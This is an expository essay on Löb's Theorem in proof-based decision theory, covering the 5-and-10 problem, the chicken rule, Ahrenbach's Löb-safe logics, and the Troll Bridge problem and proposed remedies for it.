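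Without such an axiom, the agent can do badly. Suppose action 1 yields 10 and action 2 yields 0 if PA is consistent, and the values are swapped if it isn't. Action 1 is better, but PA can't prove this. An agent that searches for PA proofs and considers action 1 first takes the actions 1, 2, 1, 2, 2 along the chain and then stays with 2, so it gets 0. If it searches for proofs in PA+1 instead, it immediately finds that action 1 yields 10.

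The designer has to know the world before choosing the proof system, because no single decision rule is best in every world that meets the second condition. For any rule, there is an "evil" world that computes which action the rule would choose there, then gives 5 for that action and 10 for any other. An agent with that rule gets 5, while a program that returns a different action gets 10. This world still meets the second condition, because all agents that take the same action get the same amount.

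Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem also meets the second condition. The predictor runs the agent, so the payoff depends only on what the agent does. A world whose payoff depends on what PA can prove about the agent generally does not meet the condition, because two agents can take the same action even if what one of them does is provable in PA and what the other does is not.

### Keeping the agent's code from its own prover

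PA derives □S → S from the line of the agent's program that acts on proofs, so a prover without the program can't complete the derivation. The simplest way to withhold the program is to give the prover only the world's code and let A be an unknown that could be 5 or 10. The prover can still show A = 10 → U = 10 from the world's code. It can't show A = 10 → U = 0, because that is false when A is 10, and the prover can't rule out that A is 10. So the agent has no proof that the $5 pays more, and it takes the $10.

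*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* proposes an agent that numbers its decisions. At decision n, the agent considers one modified copy of itself for each action. Each copy returns its assigned action at decision n and otherwise runs the usual program. If the agent can prove that one of the copies does best, it takes that copy's action. The copy that takes the $10 bill gets 10 and the other gets 5, so the agent takes the $10 bill.

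According to one reader, the proposal works because the prover does not have A's source code as an axiom. The reader adds that this restores the barrier that ordinary decision theory assumes between the decision process and everything else.

The agent can then no longer identify where its own program runs in the world. In Newcomb's problem, a prover without access to the agent's program can't prove that the predictor's run and the agent's choice always agree, so the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. Slepnev notes that an agent with access to its own program can still take one box even if someone scrambles the world's code into a different program, as long as PA can prove the two equivalent.

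Instead of withholding the program, a designer could write one that PA can't predict. For example, take the program

```
if PA proves a contradiction: return 5
otherwise: return 10
```

It takes $10, and PA+1 proves that it does, but PA cannot rule out either action. A commenter on Slepnev's post considered replacing an agent with an equivalent program of this kind, but concluded that this was less useful than it had seemed, because one would again have to find every run of the agent in the world first.

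Slepnev's halting oracle has a similar effect without any replacement. PA can describe an agent that consults the oracle, but it can't confirm a "no" answer from the oracle, since PA never proves that a sentence is unprovable. The agent keeps its source code and can still find its copies, but it can no longer predict its own action in PA.

The stronger prover still has to be combined with the chicken rule or with a search that starts from the highest payoff. Benson-Tilsen's agents have the same oracle, and some of them take the $5 because of the order of their lists. The Löb argument still works for them because it only needs what can be proved in PA about what follows if the oracle answers "yes".

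### Adding uncertainty

S holds only because the agent does not take the $10, so an agent that is never quite certain of its own action might seem to escape the problem. Such an agent would replace the implication with a conditional probability,

P(U = u given A = 10) = P(U = u and A = 10) / P(A = 10).

If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, any probability conditional on A = 10 is 0/0, which is undefined. Even a tiny chance of A = 10 makes the conditional probability defined, but Demski and Garrabrant object that it can still be unreasonable.

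An agent might be 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem. The usual argument often still works, with the agent proving that if it faces this problem, taking the $10 bill pays $0. If both bills would pay the same in the other 5% of cases, the agent expects $4.75 more (0.95 × $5) from the $5 bill, so it takes that one.

An agent that knows its source code perfectly may still be unsure whether its circuits will run it correctly, and this doubt can lead to a different error. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that is confident it almost always takes the left-hand path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane, with many other bad consequences. Going right therefore looks terrible to the agent. If it always goes left for this reason, it has made a mistake, because the bad consequences come from the damage and not from the path.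 Similarly, an agent that would take the $10 bill only through a malfunction would treat the harm from the malfunction as a consequence of taking the bill.

A reader of Slepnev's post suggested using randomness only in the proofs. The agent imagines that each agent in the world, itself included, has a small probability p of being replaced by one that acts at random. It then asks what each action would yield as p approaches 0. This works for the two bills because the world pays 10 whenever the agent returns 10, however small p is.

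Newcomb's problem is harder because the world runs the agent twice. Slepnev agreed that the suggestion works if the same replacement affects both runs, but he thought that assumption was too strong. He expected the method to fail if replacements are independent, and a short calculation supports him. Suppose the agent's program takes both boxes. If the final run takes one box, it must be a replacement, but the predictor's run is probably still the original program. The second box is then empty with probability 1 − p/2, so taking one box looks nearly worthless and the agent keeps taking both.

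### Random exploration

Exploration goes further by making the agent actually take each action some of the time. Demski and Garrabrant call this epsilon-exploration, where epsilon is the small probability of trying something else. Unlike the proof-based agent, an exploring agent that faces the two bills repeatedly will sometimes take the $10 and correct its estimate of what that action yields.

The agent must not be able to predict when it is about to explore. If it could, it could prove that it won't take the $10 in an ordinary round, and the spurious proofs would return. It could also treat exploratory rounds as a separate kind of situation and learn nothing from them about ordinary rounds. Demski and Garrabrant therefore recommend a rule that makes the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure which one it will take. This is close to the chicken rule, except that near-certainty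 triggers it instead of proof.

A reader of *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* suggested the same thing for agents that are completely sure. Another reader asked whether such an agent would ever decide anything. It would, because it can still compare expected payoffs, even though it can't prove what it will decide before it decides.

An agent that explores by picking a bill at random in 1% of rounds takes the $5 in half of those rounds and loses 2.5 cents a round on average. That loss is small, but exploration also requires the agent to try actions that might be disastrous. It needs many similar decisions to learn from, so it doesn't protect the agent in a choice that comes up only once.

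Exploration can also teach an agent the wrong lessons. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who would not steal even if they could get away with it. If the agent steals only through random exploration, the interviewer may be unable to predict the theft or may excuse it as a one-off, so the agent learns that stealing pays. If it stole as a policy, the interviewer would see this and not hire it. Exploration measures the result of an unpredictable action, which can differ from the result of doing the same thing reliably.

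In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski nevertheless concludes that an agent's expectations about actions it might take should equal its conditional probabilities. He proposes computing the two separately, so that they agree in every real situation but can differ in some hypothetical ones. He had not found a concrete way to do this.

Another option is to loosen the connection between an agent's beliefs and logic, so that it need not fully believe everything it can prove. This can stop a Löb argument, since a proof of S would no longer guarantee that the agent acts on S. Demski discusses the idea in connection with a related argument that defeats the chicken rule, and objects that it is an unprincipled exception. Tightening the connection improves the agent's beliefs by every usual standard. For example, it leaves fewer bets that an opponent could be sure to win. If the tighter beliefs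 lead to a much worse decision, the looseness protected the agent only by luck, and nothing in the theory of belief explains why the connection should stay loose in just this case.

### Changing the logic of belief

The remaining option is to reject Löb's Theorem itself. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Seth Ahrenbach drops positive introspection, the principle that an agent who believes P also believes that she believes P, which is D3 with belief in place of provability. He keeps the counterparts of D1 and D2, and he insists on keeping self-referential sentences because people can reason about them. The twelve-line proof of Löb's Theorem then fails at line 6, which uses D3 to derive □L → □□L.

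In place of introspection, Ahrenbach offers two weaker principles:

- Under Reasonable Belief, the agent believes P only if she does not believe that she fails to know P.
- Under Supported Belief, she believes P only if she does not know that she fails to know P.

He rejects the stronger principle that she believes she knows whatever she believes, because it would bring introspection back. For the same reason, he leaves out the principle that she always notices when she lacks a belief.

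The agent can no longer go from believing something to believing that she believes it. She may be convinced that a treatment will work and that anything she believes about it will come true, yet be unable to infer that she believes it will work.

Suppose an agent with these beliefs takes $5 if she believes S and otherwise takes $10. She can still work out that if she believes S, then S is true. Without Löb's Theorem she can't go on to conclude S, so nothing forces her to take either the $5 or the $10. Her action satisfies "I take $5 exactly when I believe that I take $5". This equation has only one solution in PA, but two in the weaker logic of belief. She either believes S and takes the $5, or doesn't believe S and takes the $10. Judging the design requires knowing how she forms beliefs, which the logic doesn't specify.

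There is a more serious problem with the knowledge half of the logic. Ahrenbach keeps the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, and the rule that she knows every theorem. Let N be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know N". Then:

1. If she knows N, N is true, by the axiom.
2. If N is true, she does not know N. So she does not know N.
3. Since N is equivalent to this, the logic has proved N.
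4. By the rule, she knows N, which contradicts step 2.

The argument never uses introspection, so giving up introspection does not make this logic safe for an agent who can form sentences such as N. Ahrenbach supports his claim of safety with a small model in which Löb's Theorem fails. One world in that model leads only to itself, so at that world the agent believes a sentence exactly when it is true. No sentence there can be equivalent to the agent's not believing it, so the model doesn't represent the self-reference that he requires. The four steps don't apply to belief, because beliefs can be false.

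A designer also cannot use this remedy on an agent that searches for PA proofs, because D3 holds for PA's ordinary provability formula whatever logic the designer prefers for the agent's beliefs. The remedy is available only for an agent that acts on something other than the existence of a PA proof.

An agent whose reasoning avoids Löb's Theorem also loses the theorem's benefits, such as the proof that two FairBots cooperate. Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents that use his logics would cooperate or defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

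## What goes wrong for an agent that defies such proofs

The chicken rule makes an agent ready to defy any proof that it won't take some action, and the best-payoff search often has the same effect. If PA is sound, the agent never defies such a proof, but its readiness to defy one affects what PA can prove about its options. Sam Eisenstat found a problem in which this effect is harmful, and Demski presented it in the post *Troll Bridge*.

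### A troll that punishes bad reasons

An agent can cross a bridge, which pays 10, or stay where it is, which pays 0. A troll under the bridge destroys it if the agent crosses for a bad reason, such as faulty logic, and the agent then gets −10. In the simplest version, faulty logic means that PA is inconsistent:

```
U:  if A = cross and PA proves a contradiction: return −10
    if A = cross: return 10
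    otherwise: return 0
```

The agent searches for the best payoff it can prove, and for each payoff it considers crossing first:

```
if PA proves "A = cross → U = 10": cross
if PA proves "A = stay → U = 10": stay
if PA proves "A = cross → U = 0": cross
if PA proves "A = stay → U = 0": stay
otherwise: stay
```

If PA is consistent, the bridge is safe. Yet PA proves the sentence A = cross → U = −10. Call this sentence X.

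1. Suppose, inside PA, that □X.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It does so only on a proof that crossing pays 10 or a proof that crossing pays 0, so PA has one of these proofs.
3. Combining that proof with the proof of X gives a proof that the agent does not cross, because U has only one value.
4. PA then also proves A = cross → U = 10, whose first half it has refuted. It can verify that it has this proof and that the agent's first line responds to it by crossing. So PA proves both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, which is a contradiction.
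5. The troll therefore destroys the bridge, and U = −10.
6. Steps 2 to 5 derive U = −10 from the supposition that the agent crosses, which gives X. So PA proves □X → X.
7. By Löb's Theorem, PA proves X.

PA also proves that staying pays 0. If PA is sound, it proves no better payoff for either action, so the agent stays.

The post makes the two suppositions in the opposite order and applies Löb's Theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses. A commenter objected that this is invalid because the theorem requires PA to have proved □X → X outright. Supposing □X first fixes the argument. The post also skips most of step 4, but readers supplied the missing part in the comments.

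The Kripke chain confirms the result:

| Formula | World 0 | World 1 | All later worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false |
| PA proves "A = cross → U = 10" | true | false | false |
| PA proves "A = stay → U = 10" | true | true | false |
| Action | cross | stay | stay |
| U | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| X | true | true | true |

The agent crosses only at world 0, where □⊥ holds and the troll destroys the bridge. X is true at every other world because the agent doesn't cross there. PA therefore proves X, and it also proves that the agent crosses if and only if PA is inconsistent.

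### A defensible choice for a circular reason

Demski objects to this agent's reason for staying. One would expect the agent to be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would collapse, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He doesn't blame it for staying, because the bridge's safety depends on PA's consistency, which PA can't prove, and the agent acts only on proofs. A program that always crosses gets 10.

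Some of the earlier remedies change the outcome. An agent that searches for proofs in PA+1 can prove that PA is consistent, so it proves that crossing pays 10 and it crosses. But if the troll looks for a contradiction in PA+1 instead, the seven steps work as before, with □ referring to PA+1. An agent that hides its own program from its prover still stays, but it doesn't form the strange belief. Its prover can't derive "PA has a certain proof" from "the agent crosses", so step 2 fails and X has no proof.

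Eisenstat's own post, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, presents the idea without the troll. Action 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise, and action 2 always pays 5. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves A = 1 → U = 10. PA instead proves A = 1 → U = 0, and the agent takes action 2. Eisenstat attributes the problem to the step from "the agent takes action 1" to "its proof search succeeded", which he calls "causally backwards" because the search causes the action. In a causal model, we consider a hypothetical action by cutting its links to its causes and following only its effects. Eisenstat says logic has no good equivalent of this yet.

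He devised the example to refute Garrabrant's conjecture that proof lengths can distinguish genuine consequences of an action from spurious ones. If A = 1 → U = 0 has a short proof and A = 1 → U = 10 has only a very long one, then according to the conjecture the agent would really have received 0. When the agent's search is limited to proofs of length at most n, the length of the proof of A = 1 → U = 0 grows only about as fast as log n. Any proof of A = 1 → U = 10 is longer than n, since the agent would otherwise find it and take action 1. The misleading implication therefore has a much shorter proof. *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* revived the conjecture with a different measure of length, but according to an update to that post, Eisenstat found a counterexample to the new version too.

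### How much depends on the agent's code

For this program, the argument still works if the agent's last line is changed to "otherwise: cross". A commenter on *Troll Bridge* suspected that the argument relies on the last line. The new line seems to let the agent cross without any proof, which would break step 2. But PA proves that staying yields 0 and can verify that it proves this, so it also proves that the agent never reaches the last line.

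The order in which the agent considers its actions matters more. Suppose it looks for a proof that staying yields 10 before it looks for a proof that crossing does. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that staying yields 10, and the agent would stay. So if this agent crosses, PA is consistent and the bridge is safe. PA can carry out this argument, so it proves A = cross → U = 10. The agent finds the proof, crosses and gets 10.

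Demski's general answer to changes of this kind is to change the troll too, so that it punishes whatever would count as a bad reason for the new agent. That is possible here with a troll that destroys the bridge if □□⊥ holds, meaning that PA proves its own inconsistency. This is a milder fault than inconsistency, since a consistent system can have it. On the chain, the agent that considers staying first now stays at world 0, crosses at world 1, where □□⊥ is still true, and stays at every world from 2 on. X is true at every world again, so PA proves it and the agent refuses to cross. This troll also stops the agent that considers crossing first.

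Considering staying first therefore gets the agent past the original troll, but neither order gets it past this one.

### An agent that could weigh the risk

An agent that deals in probabilities seems to have no excuse for staying. It can't be certain that its logic is sound, but it can judge that the danger is small and cross anyway. Demski gives such an agent a chicken rule that uses probabilities:

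```
if P(cross) = 0: cross
if P(stay) = 0: stay
otherwise: take the action with the higher expected payoff,
           or stay if they are equal
```

The agent calculates each action's expected payoff conditional on taking that action, and the first two lines ensure that it never has to condition on an event with probability 0. The troll now destroys the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first line.

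The argument assumes that the agent gives probability 1 to whatever PA proves and probability 0 to whatever PA refutes. Let X again be A = cross → U = −10.

1. Suppose, inside PA, that □X. If P(cross) is above 0, the agent is then certain that crossing would pay −10.
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. It can't have done so by comparing payoffs, because it knows that staying pays 0.
3. So it crossed because of the first line.
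4. The troll therefore destroys the bridge, and U = −10.
5. So PA proves □X → X, and by Löb's Theorem it proves X.

The agent is now certain that crossing would yield −10. If PA is sound and the agent assigns probability 0 only to statements that PA refutes, the first line never applies, so the agent stays.

The size of the loss makes almost no difference. If the loss from a collapse were only 0.000001 and the gain from a safe crossing were still 10, an agent that weighed the risk would cross unless it thought a collapse more than 99.99999% likely. Demski's agent still refuses. It may think the first line is very unlikely ever to apply, but it assigns probability 1 to a collapse conditional on crossing, so any loss at all makes staying look better.

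Changing the details doesn't help much. If the agent crosses when the expected payoffs are equal, the troll can punish that as well. Swapping the first two lines has no effect, because this troll responds to the rule itself rather than to a fact about PA.

One reader objected that an uncertain agent needs only a favourable estimate to cross, not a proof. That is true before the agent has a proof of X, but an agent that respects proofs must give up its favourable estimate once it has that proof. A harder objection, from another reader, is that a proof of X affects the agent in step 1 only if the agent knows about it, and a real agent knows only the proofs it has found. The step therefore fails if □X means that a proof exists, and Löb's Theorem doesn't apply in its ordinary form if □X means that the agent will find one. Demski replied that Critch's bounded theorem should solve this problem.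 It can do so only if the agent is sure to find any proof up to a suitable length and PA can prove that it will. An agent that searches by unreliable rules of thumb might never meet this condition.

### Exploring agents and logical induction

Demski argues that crossing at random now and then would not let the agent discover that the bridge is safe, because random exploration is too similar to the chicken rule. Under the original rule, the agent takes an action if it has proved that it won't. Looser versions have it take an action if it assigns that action probability 0, or a probability below some small epsilon. Exploration takes the action with probability epsilon, using a random source in place of the agent's own estimate. In each case the agent crosses for some reason other than that crossing looks like a good idea, so the troll may treat them all alike.

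In the version for exploring agents, the troll destroys the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or if PA is inconsistent. The agent plays many rounds, and in a small fraction of them it explores by tossing a coin to decide whether to cross. In the other rounds it follows the chicken rule and otherwise compares expected payoffs. Let X be the statement that crossing in a certain round has a payoff of −10, and suppose PA proves X. The agent then expects a low payoff from crossing, so if it crosses, it is either exploring or following the chicken rule, which would apply only if PA were inconsistent. The bridge collapses in both cases. PA therefore proves □X → X, and by Löb's Theorem it proves X. Experience can't correct the agent's belief, because the agent crosses only when exploring, and the bridge collapses every time it does.

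Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences by simulating a market in which traders bet on them. Demski claims that an exploring agent using this method might cross successfully for a long time, earning 10 each round, and then find the Löbian proof and stop crossing. He omits the proof of this claim, although he writes out the arguments for the other probabilistic agents.

*passing troll bridge* reports more tentative results about logical induction than about the simpler agents. In one variant, the probability of a sentence jumps to 100% as soon as it has a proof, and an agent using this variant "probably converges to failure". The standard version has no such jump, but a different loophole appears to permit the same outcome. A trader can safely bet enormous sums on a sentence that PA has proved, which pushes its price towards certainty. Capping the bets can leave the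 agent doubting a proof that the bridge will collapse, and then □X → X fails and the agent may cross. The results therefore depend on how quickly the market comes to accept proofs.

### Is it sane to refuse?

Some readers of *Troll Bridge* saw nothing wrong with the agent that refuses to cross. One explained its reasoning roughly as follows. If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and therefore that my logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency. The bridge would therefore collapse, so I should not cross.

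Demski found this neither obviously sane nor obviously mad. He worries about using "I would have to be insane to do this" as evidence of what the action would lead to. He imagines a chess player who could force checkmate in four moves by putting their queen in danger. The player reasons that only poor players endanger their queens and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate. They conclude that the move would fail, so they don't make it.

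In the discussion that followed, a commenter defended a version of this reasoning, arguing that a player whose ability varies from day to day may reasonably take a foolish-looking move as a sign of a bad day and expect more mistakes. Demski conceded the point but still objected to the circular case where a move looks foolish only because the player expects to blunder after it, and the player expects to blunder only because the move looks foolish.

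The agent that acts on proofs can partly escape this charge, because it has an independent reason to avoid the bridge: it would never take a risk it couldn't prove safe. The probabilistic agent has no such reason, because it is supposed to be able to cross as a calculated risk. Its only evidence against crossing is the proof of X, and PA can prove X only because the agent would accept that proof. Demski therefore came to think that the argument should rest on the probabilistic version.

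Another commenter distinguished between predicting an agent and being one. Someone who knows the agent's program and sees it step onto the bridge should infer that its logic is faulty and expect a collapse. But the agent's own decision would produce that evidence, so the inference is a poor guide to whether it should cross. Demski agreed.

### Is the troll unfair?

We would learn little about how to reason from a test that punishes every possible agent, or punishes one design for no reason. In his later post *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski excludes such tests with two requirements. The agent's refusal to cross must not depend on its starting beliefs, and there must still be a sense in which it could cross safely.

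He applies these to an ordinary reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards and does no logical reasoning. A troll that destroys the bridge whenever the learner explores can prevent it from ever learning to cross. But if the learner starts out expecting the bridge to be safe, it crosses for that reason, gets 10 and keeps crossing, so its failure depends on its starting beliefs. The troll could also punish any crossing that lacks a history of successful crossings behind it. Then no learner can ever cross successfully, because the first crossing would always be punished. Staying is no longer a mistake in that case, so the test doesn't count against a learner that stays.

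The probabilistic Troll Bridge meets both requirements. The agent refuses to cross, whatever probability it initially gives to a collapse, yet the troll would leave the bridge alone if the agent crossed because of its expected payoff. This doesn't contradict the optimality result for best-payoff searches, because the troll responds to how the agent decides and the result excludes such problems. In the version where the troll checks PA, the payoff depends only on the action and on whether PA is consistent, so that version is hard to call unfair.

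Demski accepts that the problem might be too hard to solve, in which case agents will remain vulnerable to it. He doesn't expect such cases to be common, and the only practical example he offers is an alien superintelligence that tries to trick an AI system made by humans. He values the problem as a counterexample to theories of what would happen if an agent acted differently.

### Separating two kinds of expectation

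Demski compares Troll Bridge to the smoking lesion, an older puzzle in decision theory in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion both makes people want to smoke and gives them cancer. Evidential decision theory judges an action by the outcome an agent should expect on learning it has taken that action. It seems to recommend not smoking, because smoking is evidence of the lesion, even though abstaining does nothing to remove it. In Troll Bridge, the lesion corresponds to an inconsistency in PA, which would make the agent cross and also make the bridge collapse.

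Both agents in Demski's post reason evidentially about actions. The proof-based agent checks what it could prove with "I cross" as an extra axiom, and the probabilistic agent estimates what is likely given that it crosses. Both follow what Demski calls the inferential theory of counterfactuals, which treats a possible action like any other new information. Once PA proves X, "I cross" implies a payoff of −10, so nearly every version of the theory fails on Troll Bridge.

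The subjective theory, which Demski credits to Eisenstat, treats an agent's expectations about its possible actions as beliefs of their own kind. Like probability theory, it governs how beliefs must fit together but doesn't dictate what they should be at the outset. One of its rules is that if the agent takes an action, what it expected to happen must happen. The theory doesn't require the expectation for crossing to fall as soon as PA proves X. The agent can therefore cross in spite of the proof, so step 2 of the probabilistic argument fails.

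Demski rejects the subjective theory in this loose form. He argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, an opponent can offer it bets that guarantee it an overall loss. He also doubts that experience would correct the difference. Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, $1 in the small box and a possible $10 in the big one, and believes that its choice doesn't affect what the boxes contain. If it takes only the big box and finds $10, it concludes that taking both would have brought $11. If it takes both and gets $1, it concludes that the big box alone would have brought nothing. Neither result counts against its belief, so it may never learn that taking one box pays more.

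His solution is to require the two kinds of expectation to agree in fact but to compute them separately. Suppose an agent's counterfactual expectations are 10 for crossing and 0 for staying, and it acts on these. The argument for X then breaks down:

1. Suppose, inside PA, that □X.
2. The agent's conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10, but its counterfactual expectation can stay at 10.
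3. The agent therefore crosses because crossing looks like a good idea, and the troll leaves the bridge alone.
4. The payoff is 10, so PA has no route from □X to X, and Löb's Theorem does not apply.

Without a proof of X, the conditional expectation can stay at 10 too. The two expectations differ only under a supposition that never comes true, so an opponent cannot exploit the difference.

The troll could retaliate by destroying the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski replies that the troll would then be punishing every agent that doesn't decide by evidential reasoning. Agents that do use evidential reasoning never cross, so no agent could succeed, and failing to cross would no longer seem like a mistake.

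This shows that an agent could pass the test without ignoring any proof that exists. It doesn't show how to build one, because the example assumes the right expectations. A general design would need a rule that produces them in problems where the designer doesn't already know the answer. Demski considers using bets that are void if the agent doesn't take the action in question. The price of such a bet would have to follow experience without automatically following every proof of an implication. That means abandoning the usual formula for conditional probability even where it gives a definite answer, and he thinks the agent would probably still need a chicken rule. He presents this as a programme with open questions, and it isn't clear that anyone has since completed it.

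Casper adopts the same solution, which he describes as a willingness to accept absurdity inside a hypothesis, and claims it has no practical downside. That claim goes further than Demski's argument. The absurdity does no harm in the bridge example, but until someone has a general rule for computing the expectations, nobody can say what an agent that follows it would do in other problems.

### Obeying and defying

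Löb's Theorem can produce self-fulfilling proofs for an agent that obeys proofs about its own action, and spurious proofs for an agent that treats a proof that it won't take an action as a reason against the action. The chicken rule removes these proofs, but an agent that follows it can face a penalty for defying a proof. If the agent could take an action already proved to be bad only by defying a proof, and defiance brings the penalty, then a proof that the action is bad would make it bad. By Löb's Theorem, there is then a proof that the action is bad, so the agent avoids an action that would have done it no harm.

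A spurious proof can mislead an agent even when it is only choosing between two bills and receives whichever one it takes. The Troll Bridge problem arises only when the payoff depends on the consistency of the agent's logic or on the rule that made it act. Demski therefore considers spurious proofs a much more common danger and warns against dropping the chicken rule without a replacement.

A replacement would have to avoid spurious proofs another way, perhaps with a full account of what would happen if an agent acted differently. It would also have to work against trolls designed to defeat it. Garrabrant's conjecture about proof lengths was one candidate, but Eisenstat refuted it and found the original example in the process.
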